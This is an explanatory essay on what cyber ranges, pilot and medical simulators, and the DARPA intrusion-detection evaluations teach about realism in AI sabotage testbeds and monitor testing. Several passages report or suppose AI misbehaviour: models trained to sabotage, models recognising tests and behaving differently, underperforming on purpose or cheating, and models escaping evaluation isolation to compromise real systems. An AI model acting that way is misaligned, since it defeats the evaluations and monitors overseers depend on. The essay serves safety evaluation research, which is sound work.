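# What cyber ranges teach about realism in AI control and sabotage testbeds

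## Cyber ranges, sabotage testbeds and the question of realism

A cyber range is an isolated, instrumented copy or model of a computer network, which organisations use for training, exercises and tests. Like a firing range or a missile range, it lets people try out attacks and defences and measure what happens without hurting anyone outside. A small range may consist of a few virtual machines (computers that exist only as software running on another computer) on a student's desktop. A large one can hold hundreds of users and imitate a piece of the internet around them. *Cyber Ranges*, a one-page summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists web pages, browsers and email among the parts it can imitate.

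AI developers now build something similar for a different purpose. They give an AI model ordinary work in a sandboxed copy of a workplace, leave it a chance to do covert harm, and record whether it takes the chance and whether anyone watching notices. This set-up is a sabotage testbed. A testbed is any environment built for testing a system before, or instead of, using it for real. Software engineers use the word "production" for the real setting, with real users, data and consequences. Developers want to know what would happen in production, but their measurements come from the testbed. Designers of cyber ranges, flight simulators and hospital simulations have all had to deal with the same problem.

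### Why ranges exist and who uses them

Experimenting on the real network would avoid the question of realism, but *Operational Exercise Integration Recommendations for DoD Cyber Ranges* (Hwang and Bush, 2015), written at MIT Lincoln Laboratory for the US Department of Defense, gives three circumstances that rule it out. The network may be unavailable because its owner will not cooperate or a sensitive mission depends on it. The side effects may be unacceptable, as with critical infrastructure or one-of-a-kind equipment. Or the real system may be too complex to learn from, because the experimenter cannot change one variable while holding the others constant, cannot put sensors in the right places, or collects more data than anyone can use.

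A range sits between the live network and a pure computer simulation. Hwang and Bush borrow biologists' terms for the three, calling work on the live system *in situ*, simulation *in silico*, and the range *in vitro*, or in the test tube. Researchers can run the same attack on a range twenty times under the same conditions. A range is somewhat less realistic than the live network, though designers can adjust its fidelity to suit the job and the budget.

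Orbinato (2021), in *A next-generation platform for Cyber Range-as-a-Service*, describes the usual teams in an exercise. The red team plays the attacker and looks for weaknesses to exploit, the blue team defends the network and repairs those weaknesses, and the white team designs the scenario and sets the rules for the other two. The range also has its own staff, who according to Hwang and Bush include test designers, analysts, specialists in military operations and people who imitate an adversary. A person or program also has to supply background activity, meaning ordinary, harmless traffic and work, because the attack would be too easy for the blue team to find if nothing else were happening on the network.

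NIST's longer guide sorts ranges into four types, which Orbinato summarises. The example in the first row is invented, but the others are real facilities.

| Type | What it runs on | Example | Strengths and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Virtual machines only, built from standard templates | A class of trainees who each defend the same small office network, made wholly of software | Needs no physical network equipment; the templates may match a particular organisation's network poorly |
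| Overlay | A real network, with the range on top of it | GENI, a research network that the US National Science Foundation sponsors | Closer to the real thing; costs more, is hard to change and may damage the network underneath |
| Emulation | Dedicated equipment that engineers configure to match a particular network | The National Cyber Range in the United States | Can generate chosen traffic patterns and attacks; needs its own infrastructure |
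| Hybrid | A custom mixture of the other types | The Virginia Cyber Range | Can combine an overlay's closeness with an emulation's flexibility |

These labels are a poor guide to realism. Ear, Remy and Xu (2023), in *Towards Automated Cyber Range Design*, studied 45 range architectures and drew up 22 attributes that a buyer might specify, including fidelity. They grade fidelity by the mix of simulation, which captures only chosen properties of the original, and emulation, which captures a fuller set. On their usage, a network of virtual machines can be emulation of very high fidelity, whereas the NIST scheme classes it as simulation and warns that the likeness may be limited. Both descriptions can be right, because a virtual machine may run exactly the same operating system as an office computer while the network around it is unlike a real office network.

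### What a sabotage testbed measures

A sabotage testbed has many of the same parts as a cyber range, arranged differently. *Detecting and Evaluating Agent Sabotage*, Scale AI's page about a suite it helped build, describes 17 scenarios, each with an environment, a legitimate main task, a harmful side task and automatic scoring of both tasks. An AI agent, a model that acts through software tools over many steps, does the work an employee would do in production. A monitor, a person, program or model that flags activity that looks harmful, takes the blue team's role. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and was another partner in the suite, said in 2025 that it helped build the suite because its earlier sabotage tests had become too limited for models that now carry out longer and harder tasks.

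The reasons for building cyber ranges also apply to sabotage testbeds, especially the risk of side effects. No company can let a model damage its production systems to see whether a reviewer would catch it. Testbeds also let researchers study rare events. Lamé and Dixon-Woods (2020) make this point about medicine in *Using clinical simulation to study how to improve quality and safety*. Researchers cannot wait at a bedside for a rare emergency, but they can simulate one as often as they like. However, isolation can fail. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, models in the company's internal cybersecurity evaluations got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised real systems, some of them at another company.

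A sabotage testbed measures how often a model does harm when given the opportunity, and how well a monitor detects that harm. Testing the monitor means counting both the harmful sessions it flags and the harmless sessions it flags by mistake (false alarms). Neither count means much alone, since a monitor that flags every session catches all the sabotage but also raises a false alarm on every harmless session.

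Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) give a small example of the pair from Anthropic, measured over whole models rather than sessions. Researchers had trained some models to sabotage the company, but not to conceal the sabotage. A human auditor working with an automated agent identified three of these saboteurs and flagged neither of two harmless models. The result is encouraging for overt sabotage, but the sample is tiny. An auditor who wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

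Even large counts from a testbed need care when applied to production, where harmful sessions may be much rarer. If a monitor flags 90% of harmful sessions and 1% of harmless ones, then in a testbed with 100 sessions of each kind it raises 91 alarms, 90 of them correct. In a production system where one session in 10,000 is harmful, the same monitor with the same error rates raises about 101 alarms for every 10,000 sessions, and about 100 of them are false because nearly all the sessions are harmless.

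### Three kinds of fidelity

That arithmetic assumes that both percentages hold in production. Whether they do depends on fidelity, the degree to which a stated feature of a testbed matches the same feature of production. Researchers use the word loosely. *Design Considerations for Building Credible Security Testbeds* (2019) defines it as the correlation between a test's predictions and real-world observations, which confuses a property of the testbed with the result it is meant to produce. It is clearer to use "fidelity" only for the testbed's features and "transfer" for the carrying over of a skill or measured result from testbed to production. The word has caused enough confusion in medicine that some researchers have proposed dropping it, according to *The impact of contextualization on immersion in healthcare simulation*.

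Realism is still a useful concept if it is divided into kinds. In *From Gaming to Training*, a review of research on simulators and games for military training, Alexander, Brunyé and colleagues (2005) distinguish three. The first is physical fidelity, the degree to which a simulation looks, sounds and feels like the real setting. In a sabotage testbed, that would mean file names, messages and logs that resemble a real company's. The second is functional fidelity, the degree to which the simulation responds as the real equipment would. In a testbed, for example, commands would have their usual effects and colleagues would answer emails.

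Psychological fidelity concerns how a simulation affects its subject. Alexander and colleagues define it through stress and fear, which a trainee may need to feel in training to cope with them later. In some of the medical literature, it means whether the trainee accepts the simulation as real. The second definition suits AI models because researchers can ask whether a model treats a situation as real, and acts as it would in production, without settling whether it feels anything.

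A testbed can be high on one of these and low on another. Doctors learning to reach a blood vessel under ultrasound guidance can practise on a chicken breast. It looks and feels nothing like a patient, but Lamé and Dixon-Woods report that it reproduces the effect of ultrasound better than high-fidelity manikins do. A range that replays traffic recorded on a real network is the reverse case. Everything in the recording is authentic, but Hwang and Bush point out that a recording cannot respond to live input, so a red team that sent a message to a machine in it would get no answer.

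### Realistic enough for which claim?

Whether a testbed is realistic enough depends on which claim it has to support. The chicken breast, for example, is a good model for learning to read an ultrasound image but useless for learning to calm a frightened patient. Alexander and colleagues conjecture that a soldier learning to aim and fire a weapon needs high physical fidelity, while one learning to decide whether to use it needs functional fidelity more than physical fidelity. The purpose of the research also matters. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023) suggests that exploratory work can often manage with psychological fidelity alone, while applied research on a specific use may have to put more weight on physical likeness.

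Claims about sabotage differ just as much in the realism they require. The claim that a monitor will flag fewer than 1% of harmless sessions at a particular company depends on background activity, because the harmless sessions in the test have to be as varied, untidy and occasionally strange as the company's real ones. The claim that a model would not sabotage its work if it had the chance depends far more on psychological fidelity, and a fairly crude environment might be enough if the model believed it was real. It is also easier to show that one monitor catches more sabotage than another than to show that it catches 90%. Lamé and Dixon-Woods advise researchers to generalise cautiously from a simulation about the existence and direction of an effect, but not about its size.

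Claims of this kind matter most when they form part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The standard definition, quoted in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), requires a valid case that the system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) traces the practice back six decades, most notably in the nuclear, defence and automotive sectors. The practice is newer to AI developers. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called such cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it will be to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Sabotage testbeds make it harder to show that a system is safe in "a given environment", because the evidence comes from a different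 environment than the one the claim concerns. The safety case therefore also needs an argument that the evidence applies there.

### How a result fails to carry over

That step can fail because the environment differs from production in some way that affects the result. Often the testbed leaves something out. Lamé and Dixon-Woods observe that some clinical simulations play down interruptions to concentrate on medical complications, although the two may occur together on a real ward. A testbed can also contain a simulation artifact, something that exists only because of how the testbed was built. Ear and colleagues warn that the sensors staff use to manage and watch a range leave foreign traces in it, and that these can corrupt the control group of an experiment. A monitor that scores well on such a range may be reacting to the traces. Both kinds of difference can affect the result even if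 the people or models under test notice nothing wrong.

The other failure occurs when the subject notices that the situation is not real and acts on it. Alexander and colleagues describe human trainees who learn to game a simulator and then perform worse in real work, because they bring habits that made sense only in training. An AI model's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the research group LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, treats it as the capability to tell an evaluation from real use, separate from a model's propensity to consider the matter and act on its conclusion. If a model recognises a test but behaves as it would have anyway, the result still holds. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so searching its written reasoning gives only a lower bound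 on evaluation awareness.

Li and colleagues found that all 12 models they examined could tell records of tests from records of real use with accuracy well above chance. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), a study of OpenAI's models, found signs of evaluation awareness far more often in traditional tests than in production traffic.

Evaluation awareness is awkward for a safety case because it can bias a result in either direction. If a model behaves well because it believes it is being graded, the developer's evidence looks better than it should. If it does harm because it has worked out that nothing in the sandbox has consequences, the evidence looks worse. Li and colleagues list both possibilities and two more for tests of ability, where a model may underperform on purpose or use its knowledge of the test to cheat. A developer cannot tell from the score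 alone which of these has happened, if any. Engineers often add a safety margin when a measurement is uncertain, but a margin is hard to set when nobody knows the direction of the error.

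## Flight and medical simulators: when more realism did not help

Trainers of pilots and doctors have argued for decades about how realistic a simulator must be. Researchers have run many experiments on the question, and most found that extra realism taught people little or nothing more. These results may not justify saving money by making a sabotage testbed less realistic, because a testbed measures its subject rather than teaching it, and the subject may be less cooperative than a trainee.

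### From identical elements to full replicas

In 1901 the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth asked whether practice at one mental task improves performance at another. In one experiment people guessed the areas of rectangles, learning the true area after each guess, until they had become much more accurate. When tested on other shapes of similar size, most had improved less than on the rectangles, and some had not improved at all. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task probably improves performance at another only where the two have identical elements.

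One participant, however, improved at least as much on the unfamiliar shapes. This person had apparently noticed that they tended to guess wrong in one direction and had formed a habit of correcting for it. That habit was the identical element, and it did not depend on how the shapes looked.

So the theory does not require a simulator to copy everything, but it makes copying everything look safe, because a perfect replica must contain whichever elements matter. A US Army Research Institute report on helicopter simulators described the institution's prevailing belief that a simulator has to replicate the aircraft to train people well.

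Salas, Bowers and Rhodenizer (1998), in *It is not how much you have but how you use it*, argued that aviation relied too heavily on lifelike equipment. They partly blamed how simulators are bought, according to extracts from a reprint quoted by Darby (2011) in *The Limits of Realism*. Working out what trainees need to learn costs money and delays delivery, so buyers tend to skip it and specify a copy of the real cockpit. Afterwards, buyers ask the pilots whether they liked the simulator, but Salas and his co-authors said research had found no significant relation between trainees' opinions of their training and how much they learned or how they performed later. They accepted the use of high-fidelity simulators but wanted buyers to show which tasks needed them.

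### Doctors on cheap and expensive simulators

Medical simulators could be expensive too, with some costing close to six figures. Researchers had usually compared training on them with no training at all, which can show that a simulator teaches something but not that its expensive features help. Norman, Dore and Grierson therefore collected 24 studies that compared high-fidelity simulators with low-fidelity ones and measured clinical performance, in *The minimal relationship between simulation fidelity and transfer of learning* (2012). The studies covered listening to the heart and lungs, surgical techniques, and complex tasks such as resuscitating a patient whose heart has stopped.

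Both high- and low-fidelity simulators consistently beat no training. Nearly all the studies found no significant advantage for high fidelity, and the average differences were only 1% to 2%. The lack of significance would not prove much alone, because a small study can easily miss a real benefit. The average differences are better evidence, because a large benefit would tend to show up in them even if each study was too small to confirm it.

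### Flight simulators with the motion switched off

Flight simulators allow a cleaner comparison because an experimenter can switch off the motion and change nothing else. In a typical full simulator, six extending legs tilt and shake the cabin. Zaal, Schroeder and Chung report in *Transfer of Training on the Vertical Motion Simulator* that about 80% of the roughly 800 training devices that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) qualifies can move in all directions.

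*Research Recommendations from the Airplane Simulation Transfer Literature* (Neal, Fussell and Hampton, 2020) describes the two usual designs for transfer experiments. In a true-transfer experiment, one group trains with the feature being tested and another trains without it, and then both fly a real aircraft. In a quasi-transfer experiment, both groups instead fly a simulator that stands in for the aircraft.

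In a 2012 meta-analysis, De Winter, Dodou and Mulder combined 24 results from both designs, published between 1963 and 2011. They expressed the benefit of motion as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.84 means that the average pilot trained with motion outperforms about 80% of those trained without it. At a *d* of 0.10 the figure is 54%, close to the 50% expected if motion made no difference. The results below come from *Flight Simulator Motion Literature Pertinent to Airline-Pilot Recurrent Training and Evaluation*, in which Bürki-Cohen, Sparko and Bellman quoted the meta-analysis before it was published.

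| Group of experiments | Benefit of training with motion (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Experienced pilots | −0.01 |
| Manoeuvring a fixed-wing aircraft | 0.07 |
| Correcting for a disturbance in a fixed-wing aircraft | 0.84 |
| Flying a helicopter | 0.86 |
| Final test in a real aircraft | 0.10 |
| Final test in a simulator with the same motion as in training | 1.19 |

Motion helped most when something outside the pilot's control upset the aircraft, such as a failed engine or a sudden change of wind, and when the aircraft was unstable, as helicopters are. A plausible reason is that the inner ear registers a lurch wherever the pilot is looking, whereas a pilot who has just begun a turn already knows what to expect and can follow it on the instruments. Experienced pilots gained nothing, even though the experiments on them tended to use such disturbances. AVweb's *Simulator Training* quotes the published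 paper's qualification that motion might still matter to experts learning to handle disturbances manually, because automation now does so much of their flying.

The last two rows are the most important for testbeds. Motion helped most when the final test was in the same kind of moving simulator, and had no significant benefit when the test was in a real aircraft. Some of what the pilots learned may have been how to fly the simulator. The tasks may also explain the difference. Safety limits what an experimenter can ask of a pilot in a real aircraft, so the two designs probably used different tasks, and the tasks that experimenters could try only in a simulator may be the ones where motion matters. The equipment also changed a great deal over five decades. Bürki-Cohen and her co-authors, who criticize the rules that require motion, praise the analysis but call it a comparison of apples with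 oranges.

No one had run a true-transfer experiment with a commercial airliner when Zaal and his co-authors reviewed the field. For the final test in their own experiment, they replaced the aircraft with a NASA simulator that had about ten times the movement of an ordinary one. Sixty-one general-aviation pilots learned four difficult manoeuvres with no, little, moderate or full motion, and all of them then took the test with full motion.

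Training with more motion improved some results and worsened others. In recovering from a stall at high altitude, pilots who had trained with the two larger amounts of motion typically set off no further stall warnings, while the others typically set off one. After an engine failure on take-off, pilots who had trained without motion reached for the pedals sooner, in 1.58 seconds on average against 2.05 for those who had trained with the full range. Zaal and colleagues suggest that pilots who train without motion learn to make better use of what they see, and keep that advantage when the motion returns. Motion in training had a significant effect on 5 of 17 measures. Chance alone would produce about one significant effect, so some of the effects are probably real, but nobody could have predicted their direction from the amount of realism.

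### Functional match, and the case for full realism

A single scale from low to high fidelity is not much use if realism helps with one task and hurts with another. In *Reconsidering fidelity in simulation-based training*, Hamstra, Brydges and colleagues (2014) proposed that medical educators replace the term "fidelity" with two others. "Physical resemblance" is how the simulator looks and feels. "Functional task alignment" is how well what the simulator does matches what the learner will have to do in practice, and they wanted designers to focus on this. The chicken breast used for ultrasound practice would rate low on resemblance and high on alignment.

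Some people in medicine would accept the principle but still ask for more realism. Brazil (2022), in *Sociological Fidelity in Healthcare Simulation*, points out that power, hierarchy and professional boundaries strongly affect how a clinical team performs. If a simulation leaves them out, lessons about teamwork may not carry over to the ward. For example, a junior nurse who readily corrects a fellow trainee in an exercise might not correct a senior surgeon.

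The Air Line Pilots Association, a US union, went further in 2007 and opposed any use of motionless devices for the regular retraining and checking of working pilots. It argued that a pilot will adapt to the missing motion, so good performance may "simply prove that he is adaptable without necessarily proving his proficiency". Bürki-Cohen and colleagues reply that pilots who trained without motion in the FAA's experiments did about as well as the others once the motion was turned on. That answers the union's point about training but not its point about checking, because an examiner who passes a pilot on a motionless simulator has seen the pilot fly only that simulator. The international working group that revised the simulator standards also distinguished checking from training, and agreed that flight checks required the highest level of device.

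In medicine, Pico, Evain and colleagues continued the debate in *From Realism to Learner Engagement*, a viewpoint article of February 2026 that largely sides with Hamstra and his co-authors. They concede that high realism may help with team crises or emotional preparation, but attribute the benefit to a good match between the design and the skill. That explanation is close to true by definition, because any realism that helps can be called well matched afterwards. Their example of a blood test is more useful. If a test that takes 20 minutes in hospital comes back in 2 minutes in the simulation, trainees may learn to make decisions that would be wrong with a real patient. Because the fault is in the timing, it would not show in a photograph of the room, and a better manikin would not fix it.

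### A learner can adapt, but a score cannot

All these experiments tested whether people learned, whereas a sabotage testbed produces a measurement. One of the FAA's experiments shows how differently the same simulator can serve training and measurement.

Forty Boeing 747 pilots trained in two groups, one with the motion on and the other with it off, and then both groups flew with it on. When an engine failed, the pilots with motion responded about 0.4 seconds faster in a first evaluation and about 0.3 seconds faster during training. The gap disappeared once everyone had motion, so training with motion made no difference to later reaction time. But a test meant to measure how quickly 747 pilots respond to an engine failure would have given different results with the motion on and off, and at least one of them would have been wrong. The experimenters had concealed whether the motion was on,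 and few pilots noticed when it was off, so a missing feature can change behaviour without arousing suspicion.

Training can tolerate such errors because pilots adapt once they fly the real aircraft, but a sabotage rate measured in a testbed goes into a safety case uncorrected. The finding that cheap simulators teach about as well as expensive ones is therefore not evidence that cheap testbeds measure sabotage as accurately.

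In a 2004 experiment by Taylor and others, summarised by Neal and colleagues, 75 pilots took a check of their instrument flying in a personal-computer device, a more advanced training device or a real aircraft, with 25 in each group. All of them then took a second check in the aircraft. The groups did not differ significantly, but the first check did not predict the result of the second. A test can give about the right pass rate for a group and still be a poor guide to how any one member will perform. Someone deciding whether to license a particular pilot or deploy a particular model needs a test that is accurate for individuals.

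### When the subject does not play along

Human trainees also help a simulator work. Pico and his co-authors describe a "fiction contract", in which the instructor explains the simulation's limits and the learners agree to treat it as real. Learners usually have good reason to keep this agreement because they will soon face the real task. Their perception can also fill in missing cues or overlook wrong ones. In one experiment on a simulated airliner, pilots reported feeling some motion 86% of the time when the sideways motion under study was absent. AVweb describes a 1976 study in which experimenters randomly reversed the simulator's banking movements, and no participant noticed anything odd.

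Even people do not always cooperate fully. Instructors know of a "simulator mind set", in which pilots relax or do things they would never do in an aircraft. In the NASA experiment, some pilots learned when a scripted gust would arrive and began to fly low just before it. They did this to stay within the required limits more easily, not to deceive anyone.

A developer cannot offer a model the fiction contract in a test for covert sabotage. A model that has agreed to treat a sandbox as real knows that it isn't, so its good conduct mainly shows what it does when asked to play a part. Given Li and colleagues' results, the developer also cannot count on the model to overlook flaws. This changes which features count as functional. An invented company name at the top of a file does not affect whether a programmer can fix the code, and a trainee would ignore it. But the name may be the most informative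 thing in the file to a model that is working out whether its actions have consequences. The training researchers had good reason to give physical resemblance less weight, but it becomes important again wherever the subject can use its absence as a clue.

Hamstra and his co-authors' approach still works for testbeds if designers start from the claim they want to support rather than the skill they want to teach. In a test of whether a model can complete a long task, and is trying to, realistic tools and feedback matter more than a realistic-looking setting. A test of whether it would do harm unobserved needs both. Salas and his co-authors' warning about opinions also applies. An expert's feeling that a testbed looks real is weak evidence that its results will transfer, just as pilots' fondness for simulator motion was weak evidence that their training would.

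Developers cannot run a true-transfer experiment on sabotage, but they can repeat a test in a much more faithful environment, as Zaal and his co-authors did. If the result changes, the original testbed was not realistic enough for the claim being tested. If it stays the same, developers should be somewhat more confident in it, although they still have not tested whether it holds in production.

The research on training applies most directly to monitors that developers train on records from a testbed. The contrast between 1.19 and 0.10 is a reason to doubt a high score from the testbed where such a monitor learned. Unlike the 747 pilots, a monitor whose training does not fit production will not adapt there unless someone trains it again.

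## The DARPA intrusion detection tests: detectors that learned the simulator

Some monitors in computer security have scored well on a testbed partly for reasons unrelated to detecting attacks. An intrusion detection system is a program that watches a computer or network and raises an alarm at signs of an attack. In the late 1990s, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) was funding research on such systems, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory built a simulated Air Force base to test them. Two researchers later showed that a program reading one byte of each packet (a small unit of data sent across a network) could compete with the best systems on this testbed. The program detected almost no attacks when they added real traffic.

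### A simulated Air Force base

The laboratory first considered using real traffic. Cunningham, Lippmann and colleagues explain in *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems without Attacking your Friends* (1999) why it decided against this. Recording a working base while staging attacks on it would have put the base at risk and exposed people's emails and passwords. The team could instead have removed the private details from a recording and then inserted attacks, but it doubted that it could reliably remove every private detail and feared that inserting the attacks would create simulation artifacts. Any real recording might also contain unnoticed attacks, which the team would have labelled as harmless. It therefore simulated everything, including the secretaries' memos and the attacks.

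After a first evaluation in 1998, the laboratory ran a second in 1999 with more types of attack. *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000) describes the testbed, a fictional Eyrie Air Force Base connected to a simulated internet. Scripts simulated hundreds of programmers, secretaries and managers who sent email, browsed the web and logged in to remote computers. A handful of real machines simulated thousands. The team matched the total traffic, the mix of services and the variation over the day to measurements from a small real base.

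Developers first received three weeks of recorded traffic to prepare their systems, including one week with labelled attacks. For the blind test, they received two more weeks of traffic without labels, containing 201 instances of 58 types of attack, and returned a list of alarms. An alarm counted as correct if it named the right target and fell within a minute of the attack. The laboratory allowed each system 10 false alarms a day, or 100 over the ten test days, and calculated the share it found of the attacks its developers meant it to detect. Eight organisations entered 18 systems. *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data* (Mahoney and Chan, 2003) reports that the best four found between 40% and 55% of those attacks.

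### McHugh's critique of the background traffic

In 2000 John McHugh of Carnegie Mellon University published a critique, *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*. It deals mainly with the 1998 evaluation, though McHugh thought many of the problems remained in 1999. The most serious problem concerned false alarms, which come entirely from the background traffic. The evaluators had published no evidence that a detector would raise about as many false alarms on the simulated traffic as on real traffic.

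There were reasons to doubt it. Real internet traffic contains many malformed or odd packets from badly written software, which network engineers call "crud", and some of them look just like an attack. McHugh found no sign that the simulation included any crud. The simulated base also had very little traffic. It averaged between 9 and 51 kilobits per second on four days that McHugh sampled, while a single university building with about 100 workstations averaged around 500. The laboratory reported false alarms per day rather than as a share of the detector's decisions, so the same detector's figure could be ten or a hundred times higher on a busier network.

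McHugh did not claim to know whether any of this had affected the results, and answered the question "Does it matter?" with "Perhaps and perhaps not". But he put the burden of proof on the experimenters, who could have run a pilot study to check their artificial data.

The laboratory had tried to get false alarms right for one detector. In *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (2000), Lippmann, Haines and colleagues say that they adjusted how often certain keywords appeared in emails, logins and files so that the traffic would produce about as many false alarms as the Air Force's own detector had raised in real use. This was a reasonable calibration for a detector that searches for keywords, but it didn't help with detectors that look at other parts of the traffic. They also warn that their false alarm rates might not represent those at any real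 site.

### A detector that read one byte

Mahoney and Chan, at the Florida Institute of Technology, found the problem while developing anomaly detectors, which learn what normal traffic looks like and flag departures from it. One of their detectors caught many attacks because of the time-to-live field, a counter that drops by one at each router so that a lost packet eventually expires. The field was one lower in the hostile packets than in the background traffic, though nothing about the attacks required that value. They then built a detector that, in their words, "could not possibly work", to find out how well a detector could do by relying on such accidents.

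Their Simple Anomaly Detector examined only packets requesting a connection, and only one byte in each. During training, it recorded which of the 256 possible values that byte took. During testing, without any information about what an attack is, it raised an alarm when the byte had a new value, unless another new value had appeared within the past minute.

They tried many versions, each reading a different byte, on the first two weeks of data. They kept those that found at least one attack for every ten false alarms, retrained them on the third week and ran them on the two test weeks. The recordings they used contained traces of 177 of the 201 attacks. The best version read the third byte of the sender's network address and found 79 of the 177, or 45%, with 43 false alarms. This would have put the crude detector among the leading systems of 1999, though the comparison is rough because the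 official scores left out some attacks for each system.

Mahoney and Chan then took an equal number of hours of real traffic from a university department's server, shifted its timestamps so it seemed to arrive during the simulation, and repeated the training and test. The table shows four of the versions. "Window size" is the amount of data a computer signals it can receive.

| Byte that the detector read | Simulated traffic: attacks found / false alarms | Share of alarms correct | Mixed traffic: attacks found / false alarms | Share of alarms correct |
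|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's address, third byte | 79 / 43 | 65% | 0 / 0 | No alarms |
| Sender's address, first byte | 64 / 41 | 61% | 4 / 0 | 100% |
| Time to live | 24 / 4 | 86% | 5 / 43 | 10% |
| Window size, high byte | 15 / 2 | 88% | 7 / 112 | 6% |

Each share is the number of attacks detected divided by the number of detected attacks plus false alarms. For the time-to-live version, that is 24 out of 28 before mixing and 5 out of 48 after. The shares are approximate because several alarms about the same attack count only once.

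The version that had done best raised no alarms on the mixed traffic, probably because every possible value had already appeared in the real traffic during training. The time-to-live version still raised only about four false alarms a day, well within the official limit, but about nine in ten of its alarms were wrong. The four attacks that remain in the second row are real successes. All four were the same kind of attack, in which the attacker forges sender addresses from a range that belongs to nobody, so an unfamiliar address was a sensible reason for an alarm.

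### Where the clues came from

Part of the explanation is how the laboratory launched the attacks. Lippmann and colleagues ran most of them from a dedicated machine, because this made it easier to record and verify each attack's traffic and so label the data accurately. Other machines generated the background traffic. Mahoney and Chan believe that this separation caused the difference in the time-to-live field, which marked some of the attacks even where hostile and harmless packets carried the same sender's address.

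The background traffic was also too uniform. Mahoney and Chan compared how many different values each feature took in the attack-free weeks of the simulation and in the university's traffic.

| Feature | Different values in the simulation | Different values in real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Senders' addresses | 29 | 24,924 |
| Time to live | 9 | 177 |
| Window size | 7 | 523 |
| Names of browsers and other web software | 5 | 807 |

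The real sample contained about four times as many connection requests, which would explain some of its greater variety, but not all of it. Half of the simulated addresses turned up in the first 0.1% of the traffic, whereas 53% of the real ones appeared only in the second half. A detector could quickly learn nearly everything about the simulated network's visitors, but new ones kept arriving on the real network.

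Clean background traffic improves a detector's score because it lacks the oddities that cause false alarms and makes attacks stand out by details that would be unremarkable in real traffic. Email shows both effects. In the simulation, only two kinds of attack opened mail connections without the customary greeting, so a rule that flagged a missing greeting would have caught them with no false alarms. The omission had nothing to do with how either attack worked. On the university's server, about 3% of harmless mail requests also began without the greeting.

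### Mixing real traffic into the simulation

Mahoney and Chan proposed mixing as a repair for the dataset and tried it on five serious anomaly detectors, four of them their own. They allowed each of their own detectors 100 false alarms, and the fifth 200 because it found so few attacks. NETAD found 128 attacks on the simulated traffic, the most of any detector, but 41 on the mixture. They also judged whether the feature behind each detection was plausibly connected to the attack. For NETAD, this was true of about half the detections on the simulated traffic (61 of 128) and about two-thirds on the mixture (27 of 41). They admit that the criteria are somewhat subjective, but the proportion of plausible detections rose for all five detectors.

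This method doesn't require anyone to identify the artifacts in advance, because the real traffic hides them if it is varied enough. All of the real traffic came from one university server, though, and most of it dated from late 2002, three years after the simulation, so some of the extra variety must reflect newer software rather than any fault in the laboratory's work. The real traffic also contained at least 33 suspicious web requests, and a detector trained on them may learn to treat them as normal.

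Mixing also created new artifacts. All the real traffic was addressed to a single server, so a detector could learn separate rules for the real and simulated parts. The researchers modified some detectors to prevent this, and for one they changed the addresses in the real traffic, but some implausible detections remained. They had little or no real traffic to add for a few services, so mixing could not remove any artifacts there. Because privacy usually prevents researchers from publishing real traffic, others can repeat only part of such an experiment. Cunningham and his co-authors had rejected real recordings partly because they feared artifacts and unnoticed attacks, and Mahoney and Chan encountered both.

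### What the evaluations did establish

The evaluations still have value despite these faults. Earlier comparisons had used few attacks and little background traffic, and a 1999 review of ten commercial products did not measure false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues called the 1998 evaluation the first "objective, repeatable, and realistic" measurement of intrusion detectors' performance. Of these three claims, realism has held up least well, but even McHugh knew of no other large-scale attempt at an objective evaluation.

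The laboratory also published its data, which more than 160 sites had downloaded by the time Haines, Rossey and Lippmann's *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations* appeared. That paper introduced LARIAT, a testbed that other researchers could run in their own laboratories with background traffic they chose. Publishing the data allowed Mahoney and Chan to find the artifacts, which might have gone unnoticed in a private test.

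Some of the findings do not depend much on the background traffic. Lippmann and colleagues found that the best system in each category detected, on average, 72% of old, undisguised attacks but only 19% of new ones. McHugh accepted that the systems detected new attacks very poorly, and objected only that the laboratory could have learned this with far less effort. This fits Lamé and Dixon-Woods' advice to trust a simulation more for the direction of an effect than for its size.

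Rankings are less reliable than that advice might suggest, because the one-byte detector would have placed above many systems that were probably far more useful on a real network. Even a claim that one monitor is better than another therefore needs some evidence that neither monitor's score is due to an artifact.

### The same faults in newer data

Later datasets have repeated many of these mistakes. In *DARPA-2009 Intrusion Detection Dataset Report*, Gharaibeh and Papadopoulos describe a newer set of synthetic traffic. They recount the criticisms of the 1999 data but leave it to future work to check whether the new data has the same faults. They also had no information about how its makers had generated it.

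CICIDS2017, a popular dataset of staged attacks, also has simpler defects. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset* (2022) found packets in the wrong order, duplicated packets, and attacks that the dataset's makers had carried out but not labelled. *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (2022) reported errors at many stages of creating this dataset and its 2018 successor, including in how the attacks were staged.

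Researchers have nonetheless reported near-perfect detection on CICIDS2017. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) shows how they could have got these results. The usual method is to shuffle the records, train a detector on 70% of them and test it on the rest. But a single attack can produce thousands of nearly identical records, so shuffling puts some of them in both the training and test data. With this method, Campos's best detectors reached an F1 score of 0.997. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks found, and 1 is perfect.) When Campos kept all the records of an attack together and tested detectors only on attacks they had not trained on, the best score fell to 0.596, and that detector missed more than half of the attack records.

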